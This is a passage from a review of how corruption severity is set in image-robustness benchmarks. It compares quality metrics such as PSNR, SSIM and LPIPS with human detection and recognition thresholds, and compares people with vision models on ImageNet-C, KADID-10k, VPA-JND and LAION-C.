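For Gaussian noise at level 5, Becker and colleagues report a 1 − SSIM of only 0.067, which would mean an SSIM of about 0.93, where 1 means identical to the original. Zhang and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.17, or a 1 − SSIM of 0.83, for the same corruption and level in the published ImageNet-C files. Different photographs are unlikely to explain this twelvefold gap, especially since Becker and colleagues' images have the larger pixel errors, with a PSNR of 10.6 dB compared with 13.4 dB for Zhang and colleagues' images.

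Becker and colleagues' other results contain a similar gap. They measured three strong blurs, one of which imitates a broken focus motor in a camera:

| Blur at level 5 | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 20.8 | 0.544 | 0.032 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality set | 21.3 | 0.491 | 0.393 |
| Broken focus motor | 21.7 | 0.497 | 0.389 |

The three blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS scores, but the ImageNet-C-style blur changes SSIM less than a tenth as much as the other two do.

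The low figures are also implausible under the standard formula. At level 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 supposedly leaves an average SSIM of 0.99. For a window to score that high, the standard deviation of its original pixel values would have to be about 0.56, but the maximum for values between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Converting the images to grey first would average out some of the noise and lower the requirement to about 0.38, but ordinary photographs have few windows with that much contrast.

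Becker and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. They may have shrunk or smoothed the ImageNet-C-style images before computing SSIM. This would average out fine damage such as noise and blur but leave changes in overall brightness, and their SSIM figures for brightness are indeed similar in the two sets of distortions. Without the code, this is only a guess. These SSIM figures can't be reliably compared with those from other studies, and 0.067 is not good evidence that level 5 noise is mild.

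This also weakens the comparison between fog and noise. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, level 1 fog has a slightly higher SSIM than level 1 noise (0.64 against 0.58), so SSIM ranks the noise as worse, as LPIPS does. But PSNR and LPIPS still give opposite orders in Becker and colleagues' data, where fog has a far lower PSNR than noise. The 2020 paper on perceptual quality also found that LPIPS is less sensitive to fog, relative to noise, than a multi-scale version of SSIM. The order of corruptions therefore depends on the metric, although the SSIM figures from COCO-Degradation are poor evidence of this.

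### Whether quality scores predict a model's errors

If a quality score reflected how difficult an image is for both people and models, a designer could use it to set fair severity levels for both. Drenkow and Unberath examined whether such a score works for models. In their causal diagram, the image determines both its quality score and the model's answer, which is either right or wrong. Nothing in the diagram makes the score and the answer depend on the same features of the image. If the score responds to grain and the model responds to the outline of an ear, the score may not predict whether the model is right.

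Drenkow and Unberath express this as independence between the score and the model's correctness once the image is given. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both values are fixed for a given image and model. The independence would hold even if high scores and right answers always went together across images. The diagram shows that a connection isn't guaranteed, but experiments are needed to find out whether one exists.

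They scored ImageNet-C images with four no-reference metrics, which estimate quality from the corrupted image alone, and used each score to predict whether each of three classifiers would get the image right. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified image ranks above a randomly chosen misclassified one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. The four metrics had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.60.

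The metrics did somewhat better on averages than on individual images. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity level, the rank correlation between average quality and average accuracy ranged from almost zero to 0.43, depending on the metric. So even the best of these metrics only weakly indicate which corruptions are hard for a classifier, and they reveal very little about which images it will get wrong.

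Drenkow and Unberath also tried scores that use information about the task. One was a classifier's confidence in its own answer. It predicted errors with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.85, even though they often took the confidence from a different classifier than the one they were testing. Another score used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to compare each image with the names of the ImageNet categories. The best version had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.69. Errors are partly predictable from an image, but general quality scores capture little of the information that predicts them.

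These experiments did not include PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or VIF. Drenkow and Unberath extend their argument to full-reference metrics using only the diagram, which cannot show how well those metrics predict errors in practice. *ML-CLIPSim* also casts doubt on human-oriented metrics, citing evidence that they often fail to reflect which images models handle best. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) points to adversarial attacks, in which changes too small for people to see cause models to make confident mistakes. These attacks show that a high quality score can't guarantee a correct answer, although they are not corruptions.

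A metric meant to stand in for human viewers need not match models' errors well, because people and models may find different images difficult. If they do, a metric that predicted a model's errors perfectly would be wrong about people. A designer therefore cannot validate a metric as a measure of human difficulty by showing that models' accuracy falls along with it.

### From a score to a threshold

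Metrics are most useful for ordering different strengths of the same corruption. If noise gets steadily worse from level 1 to level 5 by both PSNR and LPIPS, people would very probably agree with that order. Metrics also make it easy to find mistakes in a scale, such as the reversed levels of elastic transform. Comparisons between corruption types are less reliable because the order can change with the metric.

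Even a reliable order does not show where people start to notice the damage, because the same PSNR can be near the detection threshold for a brightness change and far past it for noise. Viewers in Dolhasz and colleagues' experiment could detect an object becoming about 17% brighter. Brightening an even grey image with a value of 0.5 by 17% produces an error of 0.085 and a PSNR of 21.4 dB. Noise with that PSNR would be slightly stronger than ImageNet-C's level 1 noise, and most people would probably see the grain immediately.

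The score at the threshold can vary widely even for brightness changes alone. If the 17% figure also held for a dark image with a value of 0.1, the error would be 0.017 and the PSNR would be 35.4 dB. Fine grain that is obvious on a large screen may also be invisible on a phone at arm's length, even though PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS stay the same. VSNR is better suited because it includes estimated visibility thresholds and can account for the display and viewing distance, but its estimates still need checking against human judgments for each kind of corruption.

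Recognition thresholds are harder still to derive from a score, because they depend on where the damage is. Wickrema and colleagues corrupted either the foreground or the background of about 500 photographs. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS barely distinguished between the two and mainly reflected the size of the damaged area.

A designer can still report human results on a metric's scale. Hu and colleagues did this with Δv, using experiments with about 2,000 people to find the Δv at which recognition begins to decline for each of eight corruptions.

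## Testing whether people notice a corruption

Detection is simpler to test than recognition, because nobody has to name the object.

### A detection experiment step by step

The experimenter picks one corruption, such as Gaussian noise, and applies it at increasing strengths to copies of a photograph. In each trial, the viewer sees the clean photograph and one of the copies, either side by side or one after the other, and must say which is clean. The experimenter randomises the order of the two images, so that the viewer can't use it to identify the clean one, and mixes trials with weak and strong noise. After many trials, the experimenter calculates the share of correct answers at each strength, fits a psychometric function, and finds the strength at which the curve crosses a chosen level, usually 75%.

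The data in this example are invented, with 100 trials at each strength:

| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52% | 61% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Fitted curve | 52% | 60% | 75% | 89% | 97% |

The fitted curve is a Weibull function, a common choice for this purpose:

share correct = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5^((x/t)^β)

Here x is the noise strength, t is the threshold and β sets how steeply the curve rises. With no noise, the formula gives 0.5, the guess rate. When x equals t, it gives 0.75. With t set to 0.015 and β to 2.8, the curve is within about one percentage point of every data point. This threshold is about 4 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

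If viewers guess whenever they see no difference, a score of 75% means that they saw the noise in half the trials and guessed correctly in half of the others. A score of 61% means that they saw it in about a fifth of the trials. A severity level of 0.010 would therefore be below the threshold but still sometimes visible. A target score of 90% would raise the threshold to about 0.020.

With 100 trials, luck typically moves a score of 75% by about 4 points. Near the threshold, the curve rises by about 3 points for every 0.001 of noise, so the threshold is uncertain by roughly 0.0015. The 52% score at the weakest strength can't be distinguished from guessing, but the viewers may still have seen the noise occasionally. The experimenter would need about 2,500 trials to measure that score to within about one point, so showing that a mild level is truly invisible takes a lot of testing.

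Several methods are faster, but they generally rely on viewers' reports and so lose the advantage of a forced choice. *Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that raise the corruption's strength until the viewer reports a difference, or that repeatedly halve the range in which the threshold could be. In the paper's own study, viewers moved a slider to the point where they began to see the damage.

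Eyesight also varies between people, so Lin, Chen and colleagues treat the threshold for each picture as a distribution across people. They define the "satisfied user ratio" as the share of people who notice nothing at a given strength. At the median threshold, half of the viewers can see the damage.

### Why the threshold moves

The same corruption can have different thresholds in different set-ups. For example, viewing distance changes how large each detail appears. A pixel a quarter of a millimetre wide covers about 0.022 degrees of the viewer's field of vision at 65 centimetres, and half as much at 130 centimetres. People with normal eyesight can resolve details down to about 0.017 degrees, so pixel-sized grain starts to blend together at the greater distance. Distance has much less effect on how noticeable a uniform change in brightness is.

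The screen can also affect what people notice. A screen that shows dark shades poorly, for example, can hide noise in the shadows. In a pilot experiment for *Streaming across viewing conditions*, a 2026 study of video quality, viewers favoured the brighter of two displays, so the researchers did not compare bright and dim screens directly. The study placed two displays at different distances and swapped them between sessions to reduce any bias towards one side.

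Online experiments give up much of this control. In *The First Comprehensive Dataset with Multiple Distortion Types for Visual Just-Noticeable Differences*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023) had online workers match a frame on the screen to a card the size of a credit card, which let the software show images at the same physical size on every computer. They also told the workers to sit 30 centimetres away but had to trust them to do so.

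With more viewing time, people can compare the two images piece by piece. If the images are shown one after the other, people also have to remember the first. Lin, Chen and colleagues describe one such test, in which people saw two small patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and judged whether they were identical.

Texture can make some corruptions harder to notice and others easier. It hides noise, but Dolhasz and colleagues found that people noticed changes in brightness more easily on highly textured objects.

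Whether viewers can see the original may matter most. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* describes a standard test for compressed images that makes the comparison as easy as possible. One picture stays still while the other alternates between the original and the compressed version, often eight times a second, and the viewer has to pick the one that doesn't flicker. In a small pilot study, Lin, Chen and colleagues found the flicker test about twice as sensitive as a side-by-side comparison. That figure comes from JPEG images alone, and *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) calls it preliminary. The 2021 paper also cites a conclusion that flicker reveals differences even if people would not notice them without the original.

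A robustness benchmark shows a model only the corrupted image. Flicker is a suitable test of whether the corruption could ever be visible, but it is less suitable for testing whether a person who comes across the image would notice anything wrong.

### Thresholds for brighter and darker objects

Dolhasz and colleagues used the forced-choice procedure to study brightness. They divided viewers into 20 groups and showed each group 15 photographs on a calibrated monitor 65 centimetres away. They used QUEST, which picks each new strength based on the viewer's earlier answers instead of using fixed strengths. This concentrates the trials near the threshold, where they are most informative.

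Each person completed at least 20 trials per photograph, after a practice photograph that did not count. People took 2.65 seconds to answer on average, about half the time available. The researchers used 41,725 answers to fit a Weibull curve for each person and photograph, then averaged the 75% points for each photograph across the people who had seen it.

After removing outliers, they had thresholds for 295 photographs. The average thresholds were 0.228 stops for brightening and 0.248 stops for darkening, which correspond to the changes of about 17% and 16% in the car example. These percentages are changes in lightness, a scale designed to match how bright things look, rather than in the physical amount of light.

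Thresholds varied between photographs, which the averages don't show. The highest thresholds were for images with very small objects, although object size and threshold were not significantly correlated overall. Viewers said they often looked at high-contrast areas near the object's edge.

If a computer could predict thresholds, designers wouldn't need the viewing sessions. Dolhasz and colleagues trained a neural network to do this and give its average error as 0.1148 stops, but their results list the same figure as a mean squared error. If the second label is correct, the typical error is the square root of that figure, about 0.34 stops. That is larger than the average threshold, so the network would be a poor substitute for viewers.

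### Levels spaced by how bad the damage looks

Researchers who study picture quality often choose severity levels by eye and then collect ratings to check them. In *DeepFL-IQA*, Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2020) describe a dataset made this way, KADID-10k. It has 81 clean photographs and 25 kinds of distortion at five levels each, for a total of 10,125 distorted images. The researchers adjusted the settings by hand on a few photographs so that quality would appear to fall in equal steps, then applied those settings to all 81.

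They recruited 2,209 online workers, who saw each distorted image next to its original and rated the damage from 5 ("imperceptible") through 4 ("perceptible but not annoying") down to 1 ("very annoying"). Each image received 30 ratings. To check the online method, they included images from an older dataset, whose new ratings had a rank correlation of 0.923 with the earlier laboratory ratings.

Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, averaged the ratings for each level:

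| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.50 | 2.01 |

The steps are nearly equal, at between 0.46 and 0.56 points, so the spacing worked well on average. For 22 of the 25 distortions, the ratings never rose from one level to the next. Two of the exceptions were sharpening and contrast changes, which people liked better at some mild-to-moderate strengths than at weaker ones. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger parameter always means worse visible damage.

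The ratings cover a narrower range than the 5 to 1 the designers intended. Level 1's average of 4.08 suggests that people could usually see even the mildest damage. But it does not give a detection threshold, because ratings from people who saw nothing and people who found the damage slightly annoying can also average near 4.

Liu and colleagues tested the mildest images more strictly. They selected 1,962 highly rated images from KADID-10k and two similar datasets and alternated each with its original. Workers reported whether they saw no flicker, slight flicker or obvious flicker. Based on the average answer, about 16% of the images flickered too obviously to pass. The researchers label the rest as just noticeable differences, but some of these flickered slightly, so their damage was visible.

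Across the three datasets, 3% of images with Gaussian noise passed both the rating and flicker stages, compared with 20% for Gaussian blur and 37% for a uniform shift in brightness. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences partly to people's greater sensitivity to some distortions. The percentages also depend on how strong the datasets' designers made each distortion, so they don't reliably rank people's sensitivity to the distortions.

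### RobustSpring's check on its severity levels

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few robustness benchmarks that include a test with people. It evaluates programs that estimate motion and depth by matching points between video frames. Each of its 20 corruptions has a single strength, because more levels would have produced too much data for users to handle.

They adjusted most corruptions until SSIM fell to about 0.7. They used a target of 0.2 for the four kinds of noise, because SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur, and a shared target would have made the noise look too weak. The final scores were 0.70 to 0.75 for most corruptions and 0.20 to 0.22 for noise.

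Oei and colleagues checked these targets in 14 sessions of ten comparisons each, using contrast, fog, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation. In each comparison, participants saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions, with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the most "reasonably" corrupted one. They were told the damage should be clearly visible but not so strong that the scene looked implausible. Participants agreed with the designers' choice in 87.14% of the 140 comparisons, and agreement ranged from 70% to 100% across sessions.

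This is well above the 33% expected from random picking, and it somewhat supports the idea that the chosen strengths look comparable. In particular, it supports a lower SSIM target for noise. But the three options were far apart, so the results can't show whether 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.8. For every corruption except noise, the designers' choice was also the middle strength. If the five types appeared equally often, someone who always picked the middle strength would have agreed with the designers 80% of the time.

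Participants also never compared one corruption with another, such as fog with blur, so the evidence for equal apparent strength is indirect. The instructions called for clearly visible damage, so all of the chosen strengths should be well above the detection threshold, and the study did not measure where that threshold lies.

### The same question for people and models

Chen and colleagues built VPA-JND, a dataset for comparing what people and multimodal models (which take both images and text) can notice. Its 489,065 altered images cover seven kinds of low-level distortion, such as blur and noise, as well as inserted objects, watermarks and changes of camera position.

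For most distortions, the strength rises in 50 equal steps of the parameter. JPEG compression has 100 levels, equal to 101 minus the quality setting, so level 1 is quality 100 and level 100 is quality 1. The steps are equal in the computer code but not necessarily to the eye. For that reason, Chen and colleagues also converted the thresholds to PSNR and SSIM. The table shows the average threshold levels for people and for two of the strongest models tested, with the conversions for people:

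| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | People's PSNR (dB) | People's SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 32.0 | 0.915 |
| Darkening | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 | 27.6 | 0.983 |
| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 | 31.2 | 0.991 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 30.4 | 0.950 |
| JPEG | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 32.8 | 0.943 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 | 41.2 | 0.979 |

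No single PSNR or SSIM value marks the point where people notice damage. People detected noise at a PSNR of 41.2 dB but did not detect darkening until PSNR fell to 27.6 dB, when the typical pixel error was almost five times as large. The SSIM values at which people detected noise and darkening were nearly the same, but the values for blur and colour saturation differed.

Averaged over these six distortions, people's threshold was level 12.11, which is 26.2% lower than the average for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Google model with the best overall score in the study. GPT-4o did slightly better than Gemini on these six, and people's threshold was about 24% lower than GPT-4o's.

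The 26.2% figure is hard to interpret because it averages levels with no common unit. JPEG has the longest scale and contributes almost three-quarters of the human total, and both models detected it before people did. Without JPEG, people's average is 4.0 and Gemini's is 10.8, a gap of 63%. For blur there is almost no gap, perhaps because the mildest setting, a blur radius of 1, is already too strong. People noticed the damage almost immediately, so the test can't show who would detect weaker blur better.

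The comparison also tests people and models differently. People looked for flicker on 27-inch screens in a laboratory, while the models received pairs of still images and a question such as whether there was any noticeable difference in contrast. Starting with the mildest level, the researchers recorded the first level at which a model answered "yes" and also did so at the next two levels. A second language model checked that the first model's explanation did not contradict its answer.

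Flicker probably helped people notice the corruption, and a tendency to say "yes" would have helped a model. Naming the distortion in the question also lowered four models' blur thresholds by an average of 38.4%. A fairer test would give both people and models a forced choice between two still images.

Goyal and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a related task, in which the model sees only a distorted image and picks its distortion and severity level from four options. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.6% overall, with 38.4% at level 1 and 72.9% at level 5. Three people with imaging experience averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 images, and their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time.

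So the best model was about as good as one experienced person at this task. Someone can see blur clearly and still call level 2 "level 3", so a wrong answer doesn't mean the damage went unnoticed. The people chose the right type of distortion 83.6% of the time and the right level only 69.9% of the time. These results therefore can't be used to update the thresholds in VPA-JND.

### Where ImageNet-C's mildest levels fall

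The human thresholds in VPA-JND and the settings in KADID-10k allow a rough check of ImageNet-C's level 1:

| Setting | Noise: standard deviation | JPEG: quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average human threshold with flicker, VPA-JND | 0.009 | 48 |
| KADID-10k, level 1 | 0.032 | 43 |
| KADID-10k, level 3 | 0.055 | 24 |
| KADID-10k, level 5 | 0.100 | 4 |
| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 0.080 | 25 |

Chen and colleagues call their noise setting a variance, the square of the standard deviation, but their PSNR values fit a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 255. The noise settings that Goyal and colleagues list for KADID-10k, from 0.001 to 0.01, are almost certainly variances, because a standard deviation of 0.001 would be only a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file.

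On this reading, ImageNet-C's mildest noise is about nine times as strong as the human threshold. If people needed twice as much noise to notice it without flicker, ImageNet-C's mildest noise would still be more than four times the threshold. This noise also falls between KADID-10k's levels 4 and 5, where ratings across all distortions averaged close to "annoying". ImageNet-C's mildest JPEG compression is nearly the same as KADID-10k's level 3, where the average rating was close to "slightly annoying".

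The photographs, image sizes and viewing conditions all differed, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the noise is so far above the threshold that these differences are unlikely to make it invisible. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the mildest corruptions as "negligible", but at least for noise, that can't mean people don't see them.

Brightness is more borderline, since level 1 was only just past the detection threshold for the grey car door. Without the original for comparison, people might think the photograph was taken on a sunny day.

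## Testing whether severe corruptions defeat people

Tests of severe corruptions measure whether people can still name the object. A corruption fully defeats them when their accuracy falls to chance.

### The 16-category experiment

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues designed a recognition test that several later studies reuse. In each 2.2-second trial, the viewer looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds, a photograph for 200 milliseconds, and then a mask of random noise for 200 milliseconds. Sixteen icons then appear for 1.5 seconds, and the viewer clicks on one, such as the dog, the car or the chair, guessing if necessary. Viewers gave no answer in about 2% of trials, which counted as wrong.

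The test uses 16 categories instead of ImageNet's thousand because people naturally say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". To give a network the same choice, Geirhos and colleagues added up its probabilities for the ImageNet classes in each category, such as all the breeds of dog, and took the category with the highest total as its answer. Some later studies use the average instead, because a total favours categories with many classes.

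No one saw the same photograph twice, so viewers could not recognise a corrupted image by remembering a clear version. Most experiments used eight corruption strengths, with 160 trials per person at each. Someone who only guesses will get about 10 of 160 right, give or take about 3. A person who scores at chance may therefore still have recognised a few of the images.

### A glance or a longer look

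People can identify an ordinary photograph in less than 200 milliseconds, without moving their eyes. The brain passes visual signals forward through a series of areas, and later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. The networks in the 2018 study had only the forward path. Geirhos and colleagues kept the image brief and added the mask to limit the role of feedback in people, which made the comparison fairer.

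With 2.5 seconds and no mask, a viewer can look at several parts of the picture and reconsider a first impression. The longer test therefore measures what people can work out, as well as the at-a-glance recognition that the short test measures.

The difference matters most for hard images. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which a mask impaired recognition only under difficult conditions. *Beyond core object recognition* similarly found that a mask harmed recognition only when the object was partly covered.

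Extra viewing time can make a hard image easy to recognize. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people named 69.8% of oddly rotated objects after 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. For upright objects, they scored 98.0% both at 150 milliseconds and with unlimited time. Rotation is not a corruption like noise or blur, but time probably helps with badly corrupted images too. A recognition threshold from the 200-millisecond test may suit a driver glancing at a road sign, but it would underestimate what someone studying a blurry security photograph can recognize.

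### People against early networks

Geirhos and colleagues tested twelve kinds of image change in 82,880 trials, mostly with five or six people per experiment. They compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, which were leading networks in 2014 and 2015.

People and networks did about equally well when the images lost their colour or had their colours reversed. People were more accurate on the other ten changes. Their lead was small for low contrast and two changes to the image's frequency content, and larger for noise, blur, rotation, the removal of coarse detail, and three kinds of local scrambling called eidolons. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, whereas ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle under strong noise.

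Training networks on a corruption removed the human advantage, but only for that corruption. At one strength of uniform noise, people correctly named about 46% of the images, while networks trained on such noise named more than 70%. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, stayed close to chance on uniform noise, even though the two look similar to people. In 2018, people therefore outperformed networks mainly because they coped better with unfamiliar corruptions.

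Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured recognition thresholds for two kinds of noise. They mixed photographs with noise in different proportions and found the share of signal that 20 people and eight standard networks needed to get half the answers right, again with 16 categories:

| Noise | People | Standard networks |
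|---|---|---|
| Independent at each pixel | 25.5% | 53.5% |
| Blotchy, with the texture statistics of natural images | 31.5% | 44.6% |

People needed less signal than the networks with both kinds of noise, but blotchy noise was harder for people and pixel noise was harder for the networks. No single rescaling of the severity levels could make both kinds of noise as hard for people as for these networks.

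After training on both kinds of noise, VGG-19 had lower thresholds than all 20 people. Its thresholds also better predicted which images people find hard. In a second experiment, each photograph slowly emerged from noise until the viewer could name it. The image-by-image correlation between human and network thresholds was 0.24 for VGG-19 trained only on clean images and 0.53 for the noise-trained version. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.94, so the network's thresholds still did not reflect much of what makes an image hard for people.

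*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) extended this comparison to blur, with 20 people for each type of damage. Networks trained on blur handled both blur and noise better, whereas training on artificial snow, rain and fog helped much less. Every network trained on degraded images matched human thresholds more closely than networks with standard training, and noise training produced the closest match. The conference abstract gives no threshold values, so it does not show how much blur people can tolerate.

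### LAION-C sets levels by difficulty

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built a benchmark whose severity levels depend on how hard the images are. Many newer models learn from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, which already contain blur, noise and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with its corruptions. To avoid this, Li and colleagues invented six artificial ones:

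- *Mosaic* replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of a similar colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- *Vertical Lines* redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- *Geometric Shapes* covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- *Stickers* scatters small patches of other photographs over it.
- *Luminance Checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

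Each corruption has five severity levels, meant to run from near-perfect accuracy to chance. Li and colleagues tuned the top level so that "either humans or a contemporary vision model" would score at chance. The model was ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches).

A level 5 in LAION-C does not necessarily mean that people cannot recognise the objects. Because of the "either" in this condition, the top level can meet it when only the model fails. That seems to have happened with Vertical Lines, where people outperformed every model at the strongest level.

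Li and colleagues also checked whether the corrupted images still contained enough information to identify the category. They took ViT-H, a larger vision transformer, and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with these same corruptions. Its average accuracy over the five levels rose sharply:

| Corruption | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
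| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

So most of the images are solvable in principle, but averaging across levels obscures the results at the hardest ones. After the extra training, ViT-H scored 90.0% on level 5 Vertical Lines but only 47.7% on level 5 Mosaic and 14.3% on level 5 Stickers. Li and colleagues accept that Mosaic and Stickers may have been too hard at the highest severity. Their level-by-level results for Stickers and Geometric Shapes also don't average to the figures in the table. For Stickers, they average 45.4% before training and 61.0% after it, a much smaller gain than in the table.

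Even a large gain does not show that a person could find the object. At level 5, stickers hide about 92% of the object, but a model may identify its category from the remaining background, and Li and colleagues think the trained network probably did. The check can rule out that the test is impossible, but measuring how hard it is for people requires testing people.

### The best people and the best models on LAION-C

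For the human test, Li and colleagues collected 11,400 trials from 19 students in a dark laboratory. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Li and colleagues do not describe using a mask. The students practised on other corruptions so that they would not learn to handle the ones in the test. They could earn a small bonus for high accuracy.

These are the average scores over the five levels, with the highest score among the models that Li and colleagues list individually:

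| Corruption | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best person was modestly ahead of the best model on Mosaic and practically level with it on Glitched. Models were slightly ahead on Vertical Lines and far ahead on the last three. This is a large change from 2018, and it is more convincing because people had longer to view the images.

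The best overall model, a large vision transformer named EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the "best human observer". The human figure is the average of the six top scores, not one person's result, and each student appears to have seen only two of the corruptions. The average person scored 47.0% on the same overall measure, below the general-purpose 2024 models GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%).

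Although Li and colleagues set the levels by difficulty, the average person found Stickers far harder than Glitched.

### Whether people and models miss the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make completely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure how far their mistakes coincide. The calculation counts an agreement when both observers name an image correctly or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

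expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and κ is the error consistency, which is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than would be expected by chance.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the images and a person on 60%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, of the images. If this actually happens on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.32. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to interpret κ when two observers are equally accurate. A κ of 0.32 would then result if one observer copied 32% of the other's responses and answered the rest independently.

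Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. In the example, the observers must disagree on at least 20% of the images, so κ cannot exceed 0.55. The limit is much lower for Geometric Shapes in LAION-C, where the best model scored 81.0% and the average person 34.3%. Even if the model is right every time the person is, κ cannot exceed about 0.22.

Li and colleagues report error consistencies between people and models of 0 to 0.4 in the text of their paper but 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They conclude that even the most accurate models use different strategies from people. The range is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. Some low values could simply reflect differences in accuracy. Each image also received only one human answer, so there is no human baseline from comparing two people's mistakes on the same image.

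Earlier experiments do have a baseline for error consistency between people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. On those images, a value of 0.4 between people and a model would have counted as very human-like.

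Estimates of error consistency are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 400 trials gave an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy near 75%, because κ is unreliable when observers get almost everything right or wrong. When they reanalysed earlier data, the gap between people and models remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

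### Ordering corruptions by human difficulty

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used human accuracy to put different corruptions on one scale. They took existing results from the 16-category experiment, which covered 65 combinations of image change and strength, each tested with four people. The changes included noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and eidolons, as well as sketches and images with altered textures.

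For each combination, they converted every person's accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw accuracies bunch up. The difficulty score is

Δ = (average log-odds on changed images − average log-odds on unchanged images) / standard deviation on unchanged images

On unchanged images, the average was 2.14, equivalent to about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone scored 80% on some corruption, its Δ would be about −2.7. At 50% it would be −7.6, and at chance about −17. Blur and noise with the same Δ are about equally hard for people, whatever their parameters.

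A clustering method then divided the scores into four groups. The "reference" group contains images about as easy as unchanged ones, "near" and "far" contain harder ones, and "extreme" contains those on which people score at chance. People were significantly better than chance in 54 of the 65 combinations.

Individual positions on the scale are less certain because four people is a small sample. For one type of eidolon, human accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on unchanged images at the weakest strength but not at the next one up. Differences between the small groups of viewers may explain this better than the corruption does. The scale also applies to brief, masked images, so longer viewing could change both the scores and the order.

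Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks such as ResNet, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Most models were more accurate than people on the easiest images. As the images became harder for people, model accuracy also fell, but much less evenly across corruptions. Under strong blur, for instance, people often did better than the models.

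Models' agreement with people also changed along the scale. In the near group, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. In the far group the order reversed, and the error consistency between people and convolutional networks fell almost to zero for blur and noise. One sentence in the introduction gives the opposite order, but the abstract and the statistical tests support the order given here. Vision-language models were among the most human-like in both groups, though no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

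A benchmark that averages over all severity levels would hide this reversal. Xu and colleagues leave out the extreme group when they rank models, because the errors people make when guessing have no meaningful pattern for models to match.

### Where ImageNet-C's strongest levels fall

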